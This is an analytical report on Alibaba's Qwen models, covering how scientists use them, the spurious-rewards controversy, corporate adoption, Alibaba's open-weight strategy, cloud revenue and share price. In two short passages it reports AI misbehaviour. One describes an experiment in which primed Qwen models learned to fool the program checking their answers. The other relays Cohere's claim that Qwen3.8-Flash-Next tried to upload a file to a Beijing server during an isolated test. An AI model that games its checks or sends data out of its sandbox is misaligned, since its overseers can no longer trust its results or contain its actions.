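In research papers, by contrast, Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21.3 million scientific articles for the names of language models and found 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used at least one model.

Finding the names was not enough. "Solar" is a language model, but in most papers it refers to sunlight, and many papers mention Llama only when they describe someone else's work. Dunivin's program therefore worked in stages:

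1. It searched for 159 name roots, such as "Qwen" and "GPT", and grouped the matches into 98 model families.
2. For ambiguous names, a small language model trained on scientific text decided whether the passage was really about the AI model.
3. A second classifier decided whether the paper's authors had used the model or only mentioned it. Training, fine-tuning and testing a model all counted as use.
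4. A third removed statements that the authors had used AI to help write the paper, which mostly concerned ChatGPT.

The classifier in step 3 was trained on 1,500 passages labelled by DeepSeek's V4 Flash, whose labels were first checked against 150 passages that people had coded. The classifier matched V4 Flash's labels 89% of the time. That is good for a task of this kind, but one passage classified as use is enough to count a model family for the whole paper. A paper that mentions Qwen ten times in passing is therefore more likely to be wrongly counted as using it than a paper that mentions it once.

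Dunivin separated papers that use one model family from papers that use several. A researcher who needs one model to sort medical records or simulate survey answers has to choose, while someone comparing ten models will include Qwen simply because it is well known.

| Family | Papers using only this family, 2026 | Share of single-family papers | Share of multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3,544 | 22.0% | 62.1% |
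| Llama | 1,382 | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 482 | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 311 | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 123 | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 105 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

The table covers the first half of 2026. Among papers that use only one model family, Qwen accounts for 49.9% of those that use an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT models are still the most common choice overall, with 44.2% of single-family papers, down from 80.9% in 2023. Among papers that use more than one family, Qwen has almost caught up with GPT, which appears in 64.6%.

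The multi-family figure is less reliable than the single-family one. Multi-family papers contain about 20 model mentions each, compared with 6 in single-family papers, so there are more chances to mistake a passing reference for use. However, this should inflate the figures for every well-known family, and it can't explain why Qwen is ahead of Llama.

Researchers' own downloads are too few to explain Qwen's lead on the Hub. Dunivin found about 21,600 papers that used Qwen in the first half of 2026. Even if each project had downloaded Qwen models a thousand times, the total would be about 1% of the 2.045 billion downloads that Hugging Face counted between January and July. The papers are useful as a separate sample of people who chose Qwen, but the sample is small and unusual. More than half of the papers that used only one model family are in computer science, and the newest models are underrepresented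 because papers appear months after the work.

### Chinese and other researchers

Much of Qwen's popularity in science comes from Chinese institutions. Dunivin compared papers by where their first or last author worked, adjusting for date and research field, and found that the odds of choosing an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high at Chinese institutions as elsewhere. For example, if 30% of papers from elsewhere used open-weight models, about 49% of similar papers from Chinese institutions would.

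Chinese models account for the whole difference. In 2026 the adjusted chance that a single-family paper used a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1% at Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers without a visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Researchers outside China who used a single open model family still seemed to prefer models such as Llama and Gemma to Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, by about two to one.

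That last result is less reliable than the others. Dunivin could establish a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, compared with 77.1% of single-family papers across the whole period, and excluded the rest. Qwen papers are therefore badly underrepresented, and 9.2% is probably too low. In 2026, papers whose authors had Chinese names were also more likely than others to lack an identified country. If most of the missing Qwen papers come from Chinese institutions, the gap between China and elsewhere is as large as it looks or larger, but if they come from everywhere, Qwen is used more abroad than the analysis suggests.

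Dunivin concludes that a commitment to open science is not why scientists are turning to open models. Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use Western open-weight models, though they would be expected to be if they were seeking openness. But the study has no data on motives, and price, language and access to foreign services could all play a part. Some closed American services are hard to use from China, which would push researchers there towards models they can download.

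### When a result holds only for Qwen

Researchers who rely on one model family can mistake a quirk of that family for a general fact. The best-known example involves Qwen2.5-Math-7B and comes from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues.

The experiment used reward-based training like Qwen3's, in which software checks a model's solutions to maths problems and makes the correct ones more probable. Shao and colleagues replaced the check with useless signals. In one version, the software rewarded solutions at random, which should teach a model no mathematics. In others, it rewarded wrong answers, or any answer in the right format.

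Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points even with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and Ai2's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews these results and three competing explanations for them.

Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping, a limit in the training software that stops any single update from changing the model's probabilities too much. Random rewards push the model in all directions, and the pushes should cancel out. But clipping reduces some pushes more than others, which leaves a small net push towards whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to work through problems in the style of computer code, which suits mathematics. By this account, random training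 would strengthen that habit, and a model without a similarly useful habit would gain nothing.

Another group suspected that Qwen had seen the test during its original training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Qwen probably couldn't have done this so often without having seen the problems before. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea. It examines Qwen's internal layers to investigate the hypothesis that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

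The third explanation is that strong models from any developer can benefit from random rewards. Its supporters calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. Differences in set-up make the studies hard to compare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt wording. Leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can noticeably change its score before any training. Part of an apparent gain from training may therefore come from the model learning how to present its answers.

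More recent work also makes Qwen look less exceptional. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to different versions of OLMo 2. Two versions changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical solutions with identical random rewards, so the outcome depended on what the model had already learned. When the researchers replaced the maths problems with random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem. On this account, the prompt brings out something the model can already do, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

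*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, which seems right, though the evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong. The explanations could also be true together. Alibaba could settle part of the dispute by publishing Qwen's training data. Ai2 publishes OLMo's, so researchers can check whether it includes a test problem.

Whichever explanation is correct, a team that tested a new training method only on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500 could have reported a 20-point gain from a method that taught the model nothing. The problem may extend beyond mathematics scores. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to fool the program that checks its answers. Llama 3.1 8B resisted this even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

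The number of papers with this weakness is harder to estimate. About 16% of the papers that used Qwen in the first half of 2026 used no other model family. Many of those will have used Qwen as a tool, for instance to extract facts from documents, where odd behaviour under random rewards doesn't matter. But when a paper uses a second family, it is often GPT, and outsiders can't repeat this kind of experiment on GPT because they don't control its weights and training. A paper that appears to compare several models can therefore still rely on Qwen alone for its main result.

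### Companies and developers

A few organisations have said publicly that they use Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service assistant, alongside models from other developers, and called it fast and cheap. His statement is first-hand evidence of use in a product with many users. However, it is a single interview remark, he gave no figure for Qwen's share of the work, and a company that combines several models can replace one of them quickly.

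In November 2025, AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model, SEA-LION, built on Qwen3-32B. The programme published the weights, so anyone can verify that it used Qwen. It had built other versions on Llama and Gemma, so using Qwen for this version did not commit the programme to it.

These cases show that serious organisations have judged Qwen good enough to build on, which download counts can't show. They don't show how common this is, because companies rarely disclose which models they use, and those that chose Gemma or DeepSeek don't appear in articles about Qwen. Some of the examples people cite also concern other models. Interconnects mentions that the American company Cursor fine-tuned its Composer coding model from a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. This supports a claim about Chinese models in general, but not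 about Qwen specifically, which is weakest in large models.

Investors' estimates are even weaker evidence. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz told The Economist in August 2025 that a start-up pitching to the firm with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. The figure spread widely, often without the condition about open models. It was one investor's impression of the companies that came to one firm, and it didn't separate Qwen from DeepSeek. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, went further and called Chinese models increasingly "indispensable" to developers abroad. Zhang based this on Hugging Face's download figures and the opinion of industry observers, one of them a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime.

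Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found in 2026 that 79% of the developers they surveyed used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The published results cover open models as a whole, so they don't show whether Qwen leads its rivals. Mozilla has also long campaigned for open technology.

In Mozilla's survey, developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one. Asked about difficulties with open models, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or legal compliance, and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. Someone who downloads Qwen, tries it and gives up because the servers cost too much still adds to its download total. The same presumably happens with Llama and Gemma, so this is a stronger reason not to treat downloads as deployments than to doubt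 the ranking.

### Qwen compared with Llama and DeepSeek

The three kinds of evidence can be put side by side by dividing Qwen's figure by each rival's.

| Measure | Qwen divided by Llama | Qwen divided by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads to 1 January 2026 | About 1.5 to 1.6 | About 5 to 5.5 |
| OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Single-family papers, first half of 2026 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
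| Multi-family papers, first half of 2026 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The downloads in the first row come from Lambert and Brand's count, with Llama's total estimated from its monthly average. The token counts include any use of Meta's other open models.

Qwen is ahead of Llama in every row. Automated requests to the Hub can't have produced its lead on OpenRouter or in scientific papers, so that lead is good evidence that Qwen's advantage over Llama in downloads reflects a real preference. The ratios are similar partly by chance, since the periods differ and Llama's OpenRouter traffic was concentrated in the early months.

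Qwen is well ahead of DeepSeek on measures of work that requires the weights, but behind it on measures of use where people only need the answers. A researcher who wants to retrain a model on a university's computers needs one that fits on them, and Qwen has dozens. A programmer who pays per token can use a model a hundred times larger at little extra cost, so has no need for Qwen's range of small sizes.

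In its March 2026 filing, Alibaba called Qwen the world's "most widely used" open-source family. This is true by a wide margin among scientists who publish. On OpenRouter, Qwen came close to first place in spring, helped by a free offer, but Xiaomi still had slightly more tokens. People who run small models on their own computers are probably Qwen's largest group of users, but nobody has counted anything except their downloads.

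## Alibaba's reasons for giving models away, and how investors reacted

Someone who downloads a Qwen model and runs it on their own computer pays Alibaba nothing. In November 2025, an interviewer at the University of Hong Kong asked Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, how the company profited from giving its models away. Tsai answered that it didn't make money from AI. Alibaba hopes to earn money from what people need to use AI, mainly cloud computing.

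### The case for free weights

Tsai gave a longer explanation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in 2026. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, he said that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones, while companies like Alibaba and Google can earn it from their data centres and apps.

Free models can bring Alibaba paying customers most directly through its cloud business. Suppose a start-up builds a customer service tool on a small Qwen model. If the tool becomes popular, the start-up will need more servers, which Alibaba rents out. It may also want a stronger model for the hardest questions. Its programmers already know how Qwen models behave, so they might well try Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own services. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa, a reach that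 Rai says many rivals lack.

Alibaba also earns money from chips. Its chip design unit, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 chips by February 2026, and outside clients used more than 60% of them, according to a Caixin Global (2026) summary labeled as AI-generated. On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B and began offering the model on its own platform, running on T-Head's chips.

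Alibaba could benefit even if the people who download Qwen never become its customers. In March 2025, Tsai argued that free models let anyone build AI applications, not just the largest technology companies (Alibaba, 2025). More applications need more computing power, and Alibaba is the largest seller of AI computing power in China. It had 38.1% of the country's AI cloud market in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, whose figure Alibaba cited in its June quarter results (Alibaba, 2026).

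Publishing a model also adds little expense, because Alibaba has to train Qwen models for its apps and cloud customers anyway. The main drawback is that Alibaba may lose sales to competitors, who can then sell access to the same model. This loss is small for a model that people would run on their own computers, but potentially large for a flagship that most customers can only use through a hosting service. On this reasoning, Alibaba should give away small models and charge for large ones, which is mostly what it has done.

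Alibaba was sharing models before Qwen existed. It launched ModelScope in November 2022 with nearly 400 models from its research institute, DAMO Academy, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. The article also reports that the 300 million Qwen downloads Alibaba claimed in spring 2025 combined Hugging Face, ModelScope and similar sites, which helps explain why the total was so far above Lambert and Brand's count.

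### The 380 billion yuan plan

In early 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) reported that the money was for cloud and AI hardware, but Alibaba later wrote that it also covered developing models and applications and adding AI to existing businesses. Either way, the money is not a budget for Qwen, and most of it probably goes to data centres and chips.

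Alibaba has been spending faster than its three-year plan requires. The planned 380 billion yuan averages about 32 billion a quarter, but *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reported capital expenditure of 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. Those two quarters total 31% of the planned sum, although some of the money may have gone to things outside the plan. Alibaba attributed the increase partly to higher prices for chip components, so its computing capacity has grown less than its spending.

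To help pay for this, Alibaba sold new shares worth 80 billion Hong Kong dollars in August 2026. Including capital spending, the company spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in during the September quarter. Chief executive Eddie Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

### Cloud revenue before and after January

The latest results available to investors in January 2026 were for the September quarter of 2025, when cloud revenue grew by 34%. Alibaba (2025) called this an acceleration, and growth has continued to speed up.

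| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 39.8 billion yuan | 34% | EHangzhou |
| October–December 2025 | 43.3 billion yuan | 36% | TechNode |
| April–June 2026 | 48.4 billion yuan | 45% | Alibaba |
| July–September 2026 | 61.0 billion yuan | 53% | 陈 |

The first figure comes from EHangzhou's *Demand for AI services drives Q3 growth for Alibaba* (2025), the second from TechNode (2026), and the last from 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*. Alibaba says that revenue from outside customers grew by 40% in January to March 2026, the quarter missing from the table, and that AI products made up 30% of that revenue.

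Alibaba added T-Head to its cloud segment in the June quarter, which could have inflated the later figures, but it seems to have made little difference. If revenue of 61.0 billion yuan in September 2026 was up 53% from a year earlier, the restated figure for September 2025 was 39.9 billion, almost exactly what Alibaba originally reported without T-Head.

Management attributes the growth mainly to AI. Revenue from AI-related products rose from 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter to 17.9 billion in the September quarter, at least double the figure a year earlier. AI products contributed at least 9 billion of the roughly 21 billion yuan that the cloud business added over that year. Revenue from outside customers grew 64%, faster than the total, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, so Alibaba was not just selling more computing to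 itself.

It is much harder to show that free Qwen models caused any of this. In its results for the December quarter, Alibaba credited its models, cloud infrastructure and chips together. Revenue from AI products can also come from customers who don't use Qwen but rent Alibaba's computing to run someone else's model or train their own. 饶 interprets the September results as a sign that demand was spreading from model developers to industries such as carmaking and finance.

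Alibaba's cloud growth sped up while Qwen's downloads were rising, which is consistent with downloads bringing in customers. But demand for AI was growing almost everywhere, and Alibaba was building data centres as quickly as it could, so its results would probably have improved even if Qwen had been closed. Better evidence would be how many new cloud customers had first used a downloaded Qwen model, and how much they went on to spend.

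### Why sceptics doubt the strategy

The business that develops Qwen loses a lot of money. Since the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba has reported its model laboratories, the Qwen app and its office assistant QwenWork together as "AI Labs and Applications". The profit figures below are adjusted EBITA, which leaves out interest, taxes and some other costs.

| Quarter of 2026 | AI labs and apps: revenue | AI labs and apps: loss | Cloud and chips: profit |
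|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 3.3 billion yuan | 13.9 billion yuan | 5.6 billion yuan |
| July–September | 4.4 billion yuan | 10.5 billion yuan | 8.8 billion yuan |

Profit from the cloud business didn't cover the losses in either quarter, though it came close in the second. Alibaba's e-commerce business, which made 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, could easily cover the rest. These losses are a poor measure of what free models cost. According to 饶, Alibaba blamed the increase in the loss from a year earlier on its investment in AI and on the cost of running the Qwen app, which it would have to pay even if it published no weights.

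Competition from other hosts is a more direct cost of openness. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted that the main benefit would come from hosting companies competing to offer it at lower prices. This competition helps customers but reduces income for Alibaba, which paid for the training. The model's licence restricts the largest hosts, but smaller ones can still undercut Alibaba. Even the largest American cloud companies can sell access to models under Apache 2.0 without paying Alibaba.

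A download also may not lead to a sale. Downloads by automated tests never produce customers, and many people download a small model to avoid paying for a cloud service. Outside China, where American companies dominate the cloud market, someone who needs more computing power than their own machine has may run Qwen on a server rented from Amazon rather than Alibaba.

Releasing open weights can also damage a company's reputation. Stan reports that the AI company Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Even one such report could make foreign companies less willing to buy Alibaba's cloud services.

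Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues more broadly that the supply of open models depends entirely on whether releasing them suits somebody's business. It predicts that Chinese developers of open models will have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that the effects will show in their models three to nine months later. Alibaba is less exposed than a start-up because it has other businesses and held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and similar investments at the end of June.

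Alibaba's adjusted earnings for the September quarter fell short of analysts' forecasts. Proactive's *Alibaba beats revenue estimates but misses earnings forecasts as AI investment weighs* (2026) linked the shortfall to AI spending. Wu told investors that the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment, citing changes in government policies on computing. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% the following year, down from 53% in the latest quarter.

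The sceptics are right that downloads earn nothing directly and that Alibaba has published little evidence that they lead to sales. But publishing a small model costs so little that it could pay off even if only a tiny fraction of the people who download it become customers, though the case for giving away a flagship model is much weaker.

### The share price in January 2026

Alibaba's shares rose as the press reported Qwen's 700 million downloads. Before the New York market opened on Monday 12 January, they were up 4.41% at $157.61, according to Lahiri, which implies a close of about $150.95 on Friday 9 January. Each New York share represents eight ordinary shares in Hong Kong, so this was equivalent to a rise from about HK$147 to HK$154 per ordinary share.

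A lot else was happening at the time.

| Date | News |
|---|---|
| Thursday 8 January | Reports suggest China may soon allow limited imports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips. Alibaba's New York shares rise more than 5%. |
| Friday 9 January | AIBase publishes its research on Qwen downloads. The shares lose some of Thursday's gains early in the day. |
| Monday 12 January | The South China Morning Post and others report the research. The shares are up 4.41% before the New York market opens. |
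| Tuesday 13 January | Xinhua publishes its report with figures from the Qwen team. |
| Thursday 15 January | The Qwen app passes 100 million monthly users. |
| Wednesday 21 January | Qwen passes one billion downloads, according to Alibaba's March filing. |

Alibaba had also recently formed a Qwen Consumer Business Group under Wu Jia, one of its vice-presidents, and T-Head added a new AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, to its website in January. An investor who bought Alibaba shares that week could have been thinking about Nvidia's chips, Alibaba's own chips, the Qwen app or the market as a whole. The shares had already gained more than 87% in twelve months, so a rising price was not unusual.

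The chip news is the most convincing explanation for at least part of the movement. Access to better chips would directly affect how much computing Alibaba could sell, and the shares had jumped on that news before AIBase published anything. They then slipped on the morning it published. Most investors probably first heard of the download figure on Monday, so the slip isn't strong evidence against it.

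The Monday price is also hard to interpret. Trading before the market opens is usually thin, so a few orders can move the price. Lahiri's article appeared at 5:27 a.m. in New York, after the Hong Kong market had closed. Traders in New York may have been matching a rise in Hong Kong, whatever had caused it.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Alibaba had roughly 2.4 billion New York shares or their equivalent, judging by the earnings per share in its June results, so a 4.41% rise added about $16 billion to the company's value. The downloads alone would justify this only if investors learned something on Monday that raised their estimate of Alibaba's future profits by that much in today's money. But the download counts of individual Qwen models were already public, and Qwen had passed Llama months earlier.

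### What an event study would need

Economists measure how a piece of news affects a share price with an event study. They first use past prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual one:

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

*R*<sub>t</sub> is the share's percentage change on day *t*, and *R*<sub>m,t</sub> is the market's. *β* is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and *α* is the share's average daily change when the market doesn't move. The remainder, *AR*, is the abnormal return.

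Suppose Alibaba usually moves 1.3 times as much as an index of Chinese technology companies, *α* is zero, and the index rose 2% on 12 January. Alibaba's expected rise would be 2.6%, leaving about 1.8 percentage points of its actual 4.41% rise unexplained. If its abnormal return is typically about 2 points in either direction, 1.8 would be ordinary. All these numbers except the 4.41% are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly large rise can be weak evidence of anything unusual.

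A real study would use closing prices and test several indexes. An index of Chinese companies that also buy Nvidia's chips would be best because it would remove much of the effect of the H200 news. No index could remove the effects of news about Alibaba alone, such as its new consumer group, so researchers would also need minute-by-minute prices and the exact time each story appeared.

They would also need to decide which day to study, because information about the downloads came out over several days and investors who followed open models could have known most of it earlier. If the news came out gradually, no single day would show its full effect.

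Studying several of Alibaba's download announcements would be better. Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so four announcements would have half the variation of one. In the example above, it would fall from 2 points to 1, still too much to detect a small effect. Some announcements also have other complications. Alibaba's August 2026 claim of three billion downloads, for instance, came only days before its quarterly results and in the same month as its share sale.

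The January prices are therefore consistent with the download figure having had little or no effect. They don't show that investors valued Qwen's popularity, and a study of this one episode probably couldn't settle whether they did.

### New leadership

In March 2026 Alibaba combined several AI teams into a group called Alibaba Token Hub, led directly by Wu, the chief executive. According to Caixin Global, the aim was to connect the models more closely with their applications and prioritize building the most capable ones. Since Alibaba sells access to its models by the token, the group's name suggests an interest in sales.

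AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, reported that Alibaba had put Zhou Jingren in charge of its AI division after disagreements about strategy and at least one departure. It described the change as a shift towards models Alibaba could sell, which might mean less emphasis on open ones. A directory of AI tools is a weak source for a claim about a company's internal disputes.

Zhou would also be an odd choice if Alibaba wanted to end open releases. Pandaily described him in 2025 as the main decision-maker for Alibaba's open models, and he told China Daily that July that the company would help the open-source community grow. Alibaba may well put more effort into paid models under his leadership, but its releases since his appointment are better evidence of its plans than the appointment itself.

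### Closed flagships and open small models

Alibaba's most capable models, the Max line, began in January 2025. For a year and a half, customers could use them only through Alibaba's own services, while the company released the weights of smaller models. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-Max became the first Max model that people could download, but the downloadable version worked only with text and could not handle the million-token inputs available to paying customers.

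Alibaba returned to keeping its Max models closed with Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Of the earlier Max models, only Qwen3.8-Max was open, though Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships".

Alibaba doesn't seem to have explained why it kept Qwen4-Max closed. The launch post did not mention releasing the model's weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. A plausible reason is to keep other companies from hosting it. Alibaba has not used the lack of competing hosts to raise prices, since it charges 25% less per token for Qwen4-Max than for Qwen3.8-Max. Customers who dislike its terms can still choose another company's model.

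The promised smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, followed eighteen days later. It has the same new design as Qwen4-Max, and the Qwen team said more open models were coming (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*). Alibaba was therefore sharing its latest technology and holding back only the largest model built with it.

Alibaba publishes some models, such as the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with more conditions than its free small models but without closing them off like its flagship. Constantin reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's licence might not qualify for the exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act.

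### China's draft export rules

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed rules that could affect what Alibaba releases. The draft would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Companies would face controls if they deployed a restricted model abroad, but not if foreign customers only used it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

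The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Weights that Alibaba has already published should therefore be exempt, but a new model that uses a restricted technology might still need a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

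These rules could make keeping a flagship closed slightly more attractive. Alibaba could sell access to Qwen4-Max from servers in China without triggering the controls, whereas publishing its weights might require a licence. The timing fits, since Alibaba launched the closed model a month after the draft appeared. But it had kept its Max models closed for most of the previous two years without any such rules, so the draft isn't needed to explain the decision. The draft also didn't stop Alibaba from publishing Qwen4-35B-A3B in December.

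In November, Wu warned investors about new export controls on computing power without specifying which ones. He may have meant the Chinese draft, which mentions computing clusters, or foreign restrictions on chips.

### Retreat or a settled division

Alibaba's releases in 2026 look more like a division between free and paid models than a retreat from open ones. Alibaba has divided its models this way for nearly two years, and its one exception, in August, was to make a model more open than its predecessors. It also published a model with its newest design in December, which it would have had little reason to do if it were abandoning open weights.

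Alibaba could still change which models it gives away and which it sells. Qwen3.5's open models went up to 397 billion parameters, while the only open Qwen4 model so far has 35 billion in its name. If Alibaba releases no larger open model in the Qwen4 generation, it will have made a whole range of model sizes available only to paying customers. Longer delays between a paid model and its smaller open relatives, or stricter licences for the small ones, would be further signs that Alibaba is retreating from open releases.

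Such a change would be slow to show up in Qwen's download total. Models over 100 billion parameters account for a tiny share of downloads, so Alibaba could close all of them and still have the most downloaded family. It also has good reason to keep publishing small models. They are relatively cheap to train by imitating an existing flagship, and would be among the last things worth cutting if Alibaba reduced its investment.
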